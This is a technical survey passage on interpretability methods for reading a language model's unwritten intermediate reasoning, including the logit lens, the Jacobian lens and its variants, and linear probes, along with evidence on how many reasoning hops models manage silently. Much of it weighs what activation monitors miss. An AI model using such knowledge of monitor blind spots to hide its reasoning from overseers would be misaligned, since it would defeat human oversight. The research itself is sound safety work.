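Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They ran the two-hop prompt, saved the activation from one layer, and ran the prompt again with that activation pasted into a lower layer at the same token position. The model then computed the remaining layers as usual, so information from late in the first run went through some of the same layers a second time. On questions where the model knew both facts but had answered wrongly, some choice of layers produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases. The 66% comes from Pythia 6.9B,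 while the largest model, Llama 3 70B, reached about 58%.

These percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, and with that many attempts some wrong answers would probably become right by luck. Back-patching also kept 100% of the correct answers correct, but under the same rule this required only one harmless pair per question. Changing the activations at random by a similar amount would show how many repairs to expect from luck. Still, in most of the successful pairs at the last position in Llama 2 13B, the activation moved from an upper layer to a low one, as the explanation predicts. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a way to run models, since no one knows in advance which layers to choose.

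The evidence is mixed for a more direct prediction, that the bridge entity should become readable at a later layer on questions the model gets wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it became readable at layer 11.9 on average for questions the model got wrong and at layer 8.9 for questions it got right. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it became readable slightly earlier on the questions they got wrong.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that a model can also give the bridge entity instead of the answer. They reversed the word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", and tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions in which all three items were people. The model gave the right answer 52.3% of the time. It named the bridge entity (in this example, Mozart's mother Maria) 42.4% of the time, and the equivalent of Mozart's own spouse the remaining 5.3%.

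Yu and colleagues explain that the model computes the vectors at "mother" before it processes "spouse". Those vectors are the same as in the question "Mozart's mother is", so in the upper layers they already favour "Maria" as the next word. When the model fails, the last position draws heavily on them at around layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers raise the score of the right answer, Leopold, but the copied information raises Maria's score more. Yu and colleagues therefore agree only in part with the claim that the second hop comes too late, since the model does begin the second hop but still scores Maria above Leopold. They could improve accuracy on five datasets by adding a component that lets lower layers read from higher ones.

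This result makes the activations harder to interpret, because a strong reading of "Maria" might show either a middle step on the way to Leopold or the model's final, mistaken answer.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine facts reliably when the second hop stays within the training distribution, but fail when it doesn't, even if they know each fact separately. This result also fits the idea that a fact must be available at the right stage. The paper proposes fixing the problem with a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly so that representations at different depths line up.

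### One hop after another, or several at once

If models resolve one hop after another as depth increases, someone who reads the layers in order should see the intermediate answers appear in sequence. The clearest evidence for this comes from small models trained for the purpose. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain two, three or four such facts. They tested the models on combinations absent from training.

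In a model that had learned the four-hop task, linear probes recovered all four people along the chain at the last token of the prompt, but did poorly at the other tokens. The researchers then patched in activations from a second question that differed in only one person along the chain. Replacing the first person mattered most in the first layer, and replacing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers. Replacing the third and fourth mattered most in deeper layers. So this model looks up one person after another, and its answer depends on each of them.

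Each additional hop required many more training questions. In the larger of two datasets, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops, but three hops took ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many. The growth came mainly from the number of possible relation sequences, which multiplies by 20 with each hop. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well. Introducing easier questions first also helped, cutting the four-hop requirement from a hundred times the two-hop amount to five times.

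They also proved a lower bound on depth. Suppose a transformer has L layers, H attention heads per layer and vectors of d numbers with p bits each, and that its attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question names. Then for some sets of relations, answering k-hop questions requires

L ≥ k / (8 p d H)

Depth must therefore grow in proportion to the number of hops if everything else stays fixed. But for the smallest GPT-2, with 768 numbers per vector, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the bound's denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for questions with more than a million hops. The evidence that depth limits real models comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

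Models trained on ordinary text look less orderly. Biran and colleagues' figures in the table above show that, at the last position, the bridge entity became readable later on average than the answer in three of the six models. An observer who read only that position would often have seen "Yoko Ono" before "John Lennon". However, the averages cover somewhat different sets of questions, and the model may have worked out the bridge entity earlier at "Imagine" and copied it to the last position afterwards.

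Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied longer chains in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes on questions with two to four hops, keeping those where the model answered the whole question and every single hop correctly. For each entity they recorded the earliest layer at which it became readable, both at the last token of the first item (the subject) and at the last token of the question. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

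| Hops | First bridge, at the subject | First bridge, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable before the first bridge entity had appeared anywhere. At the last token the order was fully reversed, with the answer first, then the third bridge entity, the second and the first. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They report no inversion for two-hop questions because the bridge entity came before the answer on average, but inversion was common in individual questions. The answer came before the bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions where both were readable. The figure was 46% for three hops and 70% for four.

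Some of this is probably noise. In shallow layers, Patchscopes sometimes produces nearly random text that mentions a common country or city, and a single chance match in layer 2 sets the "earliest layer" for that question. When Liu and colleagues kept only the tenth of the generated texts most similar to their questions, the four-hop averages were 5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the first bridge entity, which is almost no inversion. The answer was still readable surprisingly early.

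They explain the pattern with what they call a probabilistic recall-and-extract framework. In the shallow layers, MLPs recall many facts that go with the words so far, including facts that belong to later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out what is relevant to the answer. Recall happens at each token as the layers progress, and it also builds up from token to token as the model takes in more of the question. By the last token, the context may be enough to suggest the answer directly. In this framework the model's output mixes several routes:

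P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(route | prompt) · P(answer | route, prompt)

One route goes hop by hop, and another recalls the answer directly. A made-up example shows why inversion might become more common in longer chains. Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, while direct recall has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.3. With two hops, the first route contributes 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.45 to the probability of a correct answer and the second contributes 0.09, or about 17% of the total. With four hops the first contribution falls to 0.29, and the share of direct recall rises to about 24%. Looking only at correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did here, would therefore reveal more direct recall as chains get longer. (The example generously assumes that direct recall works equally well for long chains.)

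It is less clear whether the early answer affects the output. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing single activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject, and measuring how much the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, replacing activations in shallow layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. But the answer came before the first bridge entity in Llama 3 8B. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.4 on average, and the four-hop answer at layer 9.5. So the shallow layers at the end of the question seem to matter less in the model with the clearest inversion.

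The early answer may also be a guess. A model that has read "the capital of" could favour famous capitals long before it has identified the country, much as the tuned lens returned "red" for the color of a planet. Some of these guesses will be correct, especially when the test uses only questions that the model answered correctly.

An observer can't rely on the middle step showing up first. If "Yoko Ono" becomes readable before "John Lennon", the model may have skipped Lennon, computed Lennon at a position the observer didn't check, or produced a guess at the answer before going through the hops anyway. Distinguishing these cases requires more than the order of appearance. An observer can do it by replacing the bridge entity inside the model, as Gurnee and colleagues did using the coordinates of their lens. A monitor that looks for a premise before a conclusion should at least read every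 token position and not treat a missing premise as evidence that the model didn't use one.

### How many hops models manage silently

The further a model can reason before it writes anything, the more intermediate conclusions there are to read. Modest training runs produce little of this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt ends with a name and "was born in the year of", and the model must go through another person to find the year. Without background text, every model scored above 99% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, most models stayed near random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

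Much larger commercial models do better. In the January 2026 post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models that had to answer at once, without first writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought (CoT). A typical question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose question templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

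| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from meaningless filler tokens after the question. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The newest models tested came out in 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may well manage longer chains.

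The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the scores, but there is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text the service didn't return, which would have inflated them.

Most of these questions have a number as their first bridge entity. The 60% score is notable because the best models in the SOCRATES tests scored only about 5% when the bridge entity was a year. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, since SOCRATES counted only questions where the model knew both facts. The choice of facts also makes a large difference. When Greenblatt switched to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60%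 to 53%.

Recalling facts seems to be a larger obstacle than chaining them. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables that listed every fact it might need, so each hop only required finding the matching entry. With the question and tables repeated in the prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. An agent working from long documents also has many of the facts it needs in its context, so scores on recalled facts may underestimate how many unwritten steps it can take.

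## The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to correct a middle layer's coordinates, as the tuned lens does, but without training on the model's output. The lens measures how small changes to an activation would change the final layer, averages this effect over many texts, and uses the average to translate the activation into tokens.

### Definition and algorithm

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it relates the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t to the final residual-stream vector at position t′, where t′ is either t or a later position. Both vectors have d entries, so the Jacobian is a d × d matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes when we change entry j of h slightly and let the remaining layers recompute.

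Every text and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The lens uses their average,

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where the expectation runs over all pairs with t′ ≥ t and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's initial training data. The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

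The algorithm builds the average matrix one row at a time:

1. Run the model on a sequence and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Choose one entry i of the final vector and add up its values over all positions. Use backpropagation, the procedure that also computes derivatives during training, to find how this sum depends on the activation at every layer and position. Attention can't look ahead, so each activation affects only its own position and later ones.
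3. For each layer, average the result over positions. This gives row i of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat for all d entries and all sequences, then average the matrices over the sequences.

(Step 2 adds up the later positions where the definition averages them. With sequences of equal length, this only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalisation removes.)

Each sequence takes d backward passes, but each pass covers all layers. For a model with 8,192 entries per vector, 1,000 sequences would take about 8.2 million passes. Far fewer sequences are enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediates. A sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions, so even ten sequences provide many Jacobians to average. Fitting takes about 22 seconds per sequence for the 355-million-parameter version of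 GPT-2 on one L4 graphics card. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four sequences took about an hour on eight H200 cards.

Reading takes much less computation. For each layer read, the lens requires one matrix multiplication in addition to the unembedding. Ranking the full vocabulary at one layer of that same GPT-2 model adds about 17% to the computation for each token. A monitor that watches for only 1,000 chosen tokens can compute a fixed vector for each of them in advance, then take each vector's inner product with h. Taking these inner products at five layers adds less than 2%.

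The choice of target layer also matters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. They suspect the last layer mostly refines the next-token probabilities. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a similar problem, which Brauer had described in the post *J-lens shouldn't target the final layer by default*. On DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, a lens aimed at the final layer raised the scores of all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network, which an observer could easily mistake for a calculation in progress.

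### The three-word example again

In the earlier example, the vocabulary consisted of "Mars" with the vector (1, 0), "red" with (0, 1) and "vah" with (−1, 0). The activation (2, 1) stood mostly for Mars. Suppose an even earlier layer stores the same information with the two entries swapped, as h = (1, 2), and the later layers swap them back.

The logit lens doesn't account for the swap. It gives "Mars" a score of 1, "red" a score of 2 and the third token a score of −1, so "red" comes first with a probability of 0.71, and "Mars" gets 0.26.

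To find the Jacobian, we change one entry at a time. Raising the first entry of h by 0.1 raises the second entry of the final vector by 0.1 and leaves the first alone. Raising the second entry of h does the reverse. The matrix is therefore

J = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

and J h = (2, 1). The lens now gives "Mars" a probability of 0.72 and "red" 0.27, which is what the logit lens returned at the later layer. Here the later layers do the same thing on every text, so the average Jacobian equals each individual one. In a real model they differ, and the average is only an approximation.

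### Why a derivative is less likely to skip to the answer

In the earlier example, the tuned lens failed to show Mars because it had learned the bias (0, 2), which favoured "red" whatever the activation contained. The Jacobian lens can't include such a bias, because it is made of derivatives and the derivative of a constant is zero.

The tuned lens can also use its matrix to predict results that only the later layers compute, as a regression does. Regressions and derivatives both give a linear approximation of what the later layers do. A regression finds the final vector that usually goes with a given activation, including everything the later layers compute from it. A derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is usually too small to trigger a further step such as looking up the color of Mars.

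For example, let x be the Mars component of an activation. The later layers pass x on unchanged, and they add 3 units of "red" if x is above 1. Suppose x is 2 in half of all texts and 0 in the other half. "Red" then rises from 0 to 3 as x rises from 0 to 2, so a regression fits a slope of 1.5. Given an activation with x = 2, it predicts a score of 2 for "Mars" and 3 for "red", which ranks the answer above the intermediate step. But if we nudge x from 2 to 2.01, the "Mars" score rises by 0.01 and the "red" score doesn't change. The same is true near x = 0, so for x = 2 the averaged derivative gives a score of 2 for "Mars" and 0 for "red".

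This advantage depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result called Stein's lemma to show that the two approaches coincide if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With f for the function that the later layers compute,

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear regression. Suppose x in the example follows a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and spread as before, both 1. Many texts now lie close to the threshold, where a tiny change in x switches "red" on. The average derivative and the regression slope for "red" both become about 1.2. At x = 2, "red" therefore scores about 2.4, which is higher than "Mars", so the Jacobian lens also ranks the answer above the intermediate step.

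*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects to the regression account because real activations are far from Gaussian, and a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues treat the gap between the averaged derivative and the regression slope as an error. They found that it grows with distance from the output in Qwen3-8B, and they use it to explain why the lens fails in early layers. But some of this gap is desirable when looking for intermediate conclusions, because a perfect regression would have the same problem as the tuned lens.

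Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from how the concept is used in a particular context. A slightly stronger Mars signal could well make "red" more likely on a question about color and "Phobos" more likely on a question about moons. Suppose the signal raises a different word by 1 in each of ten contexts, and raises "Mars" by 0.5 in all of them. The average is 0.5 for "Mars" and 0.1 for each of the other words.

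Ostrow and colleagues work out more exactly what survives the averaging. For a direction v of length one in the middle layer, they write the length of its image under the lens as a product:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is high if it is the same in different texts. The lens therefore gives more weight to directions with large, steady effects, such as those representing the topic of a document. It gives less weight to information whose effect depends heavily on context or changes quickly, such as the type of word. In four open models, the leading lens directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions.

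One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments fits this theory. They gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked it for that word. The model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readout. It did appear over the same passage when they asked the model what part of speech would come next.

Signal size is not one of the three factors, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for arbitrarily little of the variation in the activations. This agrees with measurements on the Claude models, where a combination of up to 25 lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variance. A short list of top tokens therefore leaves out most of what the activation contains.

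Ostrow and colleagues found that a model's average Jacobian can look quite unlike any of the individual Jacobians that went into it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the J++-lens, a variant that addresses this by sorting the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobians within each cluster and combining the eight matrices with learned weights. Yan and colleagues used a simpler method. They noticed that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and that keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens considerably better at finding intermediates.

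### Three steps of arithmetic

The clearest example of the lens following a computation is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing out any intermediate steps. A model solving this step by step has to compute 21, then 42, then 49.

Gurnee and colleagues tracked the ranks of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of the prompt. None of them appeared in roughly the first third of the network. They then rose in rank together until about layer 71, on the scale from 0 to 100, where their ranks diverged. The number 21 was the first to reach the top rank, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the numbers also affect the answer at these depths.

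The separation of the three numbers is better evidence than their joint rise. All three might rise early because the model expects to write a number, much as all number tokens rose together in DeepSeek V3. The timing is imprecise because the study sampled only 25 layers, so a gap of eight on this scale is only two sampled layers. But the order is the one the calculation requires, whereas in the readouts of long factual chains, the final answer often became readable before the steps that should lead to it.

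### Recovery on six kinds of prompt

A single calculation could be a lucky choice, so Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediates. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that is neither in the input nor the next word of the output. The table gives an example of each type. (Several of these come from a later study that used similar prompts.)

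| Prompt type | Example | Intermediate | Jacobian lens's margin over logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The color of the fourth planet | Mars | Modest |
| Association | Strangers whisper about a shopper and take photos | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | Large |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 | 21 | Large |
| Poetry | A first line that ends in "fog" and mentions a wagging tail | dog | Large |
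| Typo | "resturant" | restaurant | Large |

For each prompt, the researchers chose one token position in advance. They counted the intermediate as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at that position in any layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered. Each lens's score is the area under the curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets.

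A hit at any layer counts equally toward this score, so a lens doesn't score higher for finding the intermediate earlier. That may be why the margin is modest on multihop questions. The logit lens also finds "Mars", but at a later layer.

Part of the advantage probably comes from including later positions. When the model works out a rhyme at the end of a line, it will write the word several tokens later, so a lens that covers only the next token is less likely to show it. An outside reviewer of the paper concluded from its figures that versions of the lens restricted to the current position were only mildly better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the different versions as fairly consistent, and add that the restricted one still gave better readouts than the logit lens in some earlier layers.

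All the intermediates in this test are single tokens, which suits every vocabulary lens. With 25 layers and ten tokens at each, a lens could return up to 250 words, and the test checks only whether the right one is among them. This is a reasonable way to compare lenses, but it doesn't measure how often someone without an answer key would draw the wrong conclusion. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". Both seem sensible, but there is no answer key to check them against, as there is for "Mars".

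The Jacobian lens predicts the model's next token less accurately than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength. That is fair for prompts with a hidden step, but on ordinary text a poor score could also come from noise, so it isn't by itself evidence in the lens's favour.

### Concepts that need more than one token

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so when a concept's name takes several tokens, the lens can show only fragments and the reader has to guess the rest. It shows "photosynthesis" as "phot", and in a transcript about blackmail it returned "black" and "ext".

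The concepts the lens can name depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen models have single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". In a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, such tokens appeared after ambiguous text, for example when an unexpected line break suggested that a sentence might be a song lyric. An English-language model might represent the same concept without a single token for it.

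Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to deal with longer words. They chose about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages for each one that lead up to the word without using it. They then ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. With μ_w for the average for word w, μ for the average over all words and Σ for the covariance of the activations, the direction for w is

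t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. To read an activation, one takes its inner product with each t_w and ranks the words by the results.

On 126 multihop prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the intermediates got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length, though slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on single tokens. It found both "blackmail" and "photosynthesis".

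The template lens has its own problems. Someone has to choose the words in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, which adds up to several million for the whole list. A few words kept ranking near the top for unrelated texts, and the researchers simply removed them. In one set of transcripts, the word the model was about to write was in the top ten at the final layer only 67% of the time.

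By Stein's lemma, the template lens would roughly match the Jacobian lens if activations were Gaussian. In practice, the template lens tends to skip intermediate conclusions and show the answer. This is some evidence that using derivatives instead of regression matters in real models, although the lenses also use different texts, which could contribute to the difference.

Longer words help, but a list of concepts still doesn't show how they relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model working out how many legs a spider has, or from one that has just read about eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that they can't make sense of the top tokens at some positions and don't know why. The oracle lens, a further extension that trains other models to produce whole phrases, is closer to the free-text decoders.

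### Early layers and the R-lens

The Jacobian lens returned mostly noise in the first third of the Claude models' layers. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether these layers contain nothing that a model could put into words, or whether they contain such content but the lens can't read it. Results from the R-lens, a variant from August 2026, support the second explanation, at least for several open models.

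The R-lens keeps the definition of the Jacobian lens but computes the derivatives differently. Backpropagation from the last layer to an early one passes through dozens of layers, and errors in the linear approximation can build up. The R-lens borrows three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. One rule treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. Another applies to the function z · sigmoid(z), which many models use in their MLPs. It treats sigmoid(z) as a fixed number, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant.

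The last rule applies where an MLP multiplies two signals. If both signals equal x, their product is x² and the ordinary derivative is 2x. Multiplying this derivative by x gives 2x², so the linear approximation is twice the actual output. The R-lens halves the derivative to correct for this.

The R-lens's developers tested it on five of the six prompt types, leaving out order of operations, and measured how often the intermediate was in the top ten at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage over the Jacobian lens on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only part of its network for each token). It did better on every other model, and the gain grew with model size. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token.

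In individual readouts, the R-lens can find a concept many layers earlier than the Jacobian lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens at layer 14. For "Michael Jordan", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On the misspelled word "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed "against" at that position. In nearly all cases, removing the R-lens directions for an intermediate conclusion reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens directions did.

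These results show that early layers contain readable information, but "Japan" at layer 2 may not be a step towards the answer. A model that reads "sushi" probably retrieves Japan along with other associations, whatever the question is. The Jacobian lens also found most of the concepts that the R-lens found early, but at later layers. The R-lens is therefore mainly useful for tracing when a concept forms. It is less useful for a monitor that only needs to find the concept at some layer, except in cases such as "Verona", where the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5 and the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

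### Replications on open models

The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original findings with a lens fitted on only 25 sequences. An attempt on two small versions of GPT-2 failed. The experimenter took 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter version. In the early layers of the smaller model, the Jacobian lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was never worse than 43.

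This part of the experiment tested next-token prediction, which the Jacobian lens also failed at on the Claude models, and none of the prompts had a known intermediate conclusion to check the lens against. The results for later tokens are stronger evidence against the lens. It is supposed to reflect what a model may write later as well as next, but it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the following five tokens. GPT-2 may be a poor model for showing an improvement, because the logit lens already works unusually well on it.

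Fitting choices also matter in small models. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, which often have extremely large activations, improved the Jacobian lens's early ranks up to twentyfold, though it still did worse than the logit lens. In separate work on the larger of the two models, the Jacobian lens gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J, which mixes in some of the logit lens, improved its next-token predictions at every layer. At layer 12, the mixture did slightly better than the logit lens alone.

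Critics have also objected that a lens can score well by favouring common tokens. Both lenses end with the same normalisation and unembedding, which in GPT-2 add a fixed bias to each token's score. This bias has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the experimenter subtracted it, the ranks of the right tokens got much worse for both lenses, but the logit lens still did better at every layer. The bias therefore inflates both lenses' scores but does not explain the difference between them.

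Another test shows how misleading such scores can be. When the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero, the Jacobian lens had the better score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

The most informative comparison on a large open model comes from an appendix to *Reading Between the Dots*. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add the atomic numbers of two elements, with ten meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They fitted a Jacobian lens on 100 sequences and examined the 244 of 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly. They checked at every layer and position whether the highest-ranked whole number was correct. The table gives the success rate for each value at its best combination of layer and position.

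| Value | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 78.7% | 77.5% | 50 |
| Second atomic number | 57.8% | 59.8% | 51 |
| Sum | 88.5% | 88.1% | 59 |

Both lenses did best at the same layers and positions, and their success rates differed by at most two percentage points. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens didn't find the values earlier or more reliably than the other one.

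This seems to conflict with the large margin that Gurnee and colleagues found on order of operations, but the tests differ in several ways. The best layers here are all in the last fifth of the network, where the two lenses also largely agreed on the Claude models. Brauer and colleagues aimed their lens at the final layer, and they ranked whole numbers only against each other. This ranking was sensible because the Jacobian lens raises all number tokens together, but it also helps the logit lens by excluding the meaningless fragments that often fill its top ranks. An auditor who already knows to look for a number in the late layers may therefore gain nothing from the Jacobian lens. It is more likely to help in earlier layers, or when the auditor doesn't know what kind of word to expect.

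## Trained probes for inferred facts about the user and the setting

To build a probe, a researcher first has to pick one variable, such as the user's age or whether the model takes the situation to be a test. This differs from a lens, which ranks a whole vocabulary and can be used without deciding in advance what to look for. Probes suit conclusions that have no obvious one-word name, and each gives a single score that a program can compare with a threshold. But researchers won't build a probe for a conclusion they haven't thought of. When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed user who had written in English, probes for age, gender and education would not have shown why.

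### How researchers build a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a chat model has inferred that its user is a child. As with the Mars probe, we need labelled examples, in this case conversations with children and with adults. We also need the activation h for each conversation, often taken at the last token of the user's message. There are two common ways to fit the classifier.

Logistic regression learns a vector of weights θ and a constant b:

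p(child) = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts θ and b until conversations with children get probabilities near 1 and the others get probabilities near 0, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The difference of means is simpler and works with very few examples:

v = (mean of h over children) − (mean of h over adults)

score(h) = v·h / ‖v‖

It ignores how the entries of h vary together, so it often separates the training data less well than logistic regression, but it is also less able to fit noise in that data.

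Researchers usually repeat the fitting at many layers, choose the best layer on one set of new conversations and report results on another. A common measure is the AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen child's conversation higher than a randomly chosen adult's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Probes need to be tested on new data because a linear classifier with 5,120 entries per vector can perfectly fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 5,120 linearly independent vectors. But new data from the same source doesn't help if something else is correlated with the label. Say h has two entries, one for how young the user seems and one for whether the message is about homework. If every child in our data asks about homework and no adult does, the means might be (3, 5) for children and (1, 1) for adults. Then v = (2, 4), and v·h is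 26 for a typical child and 6 for a typical adult, with a threshold of 16 halfway between. The probe makes no mistakes on more data of this kind. Yet it classifies a teacher who asks about homework, with h = (1, 5) and a score of 22, as a child, and a child who asks about football, with h = (3, 1) and a score of 10, as an adult.

Balancing homework questions across the two groups fixes this. If half of each group asks about homework, the means become (3, 3) and (1, 3), v becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies the teacher and the young football fan correctly.

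### Control tasks and what they miss

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with the problem of excess freedom. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising it. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the probe's success memorisation leaves unexplained:

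selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This is one reason most probes for language models are still linear. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

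*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too artificial. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. Recent work adapts the control to whatever shortcut seems likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will correct an answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes outperform this control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

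Random labels would not expose the homework problem, because a probe that relies on mentions of homework fails when we randomise the labels and so looks highly selective. To detect this problem, we need to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. If word counts predict the label as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has inferred anything about age.

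### Age, gender, education and class

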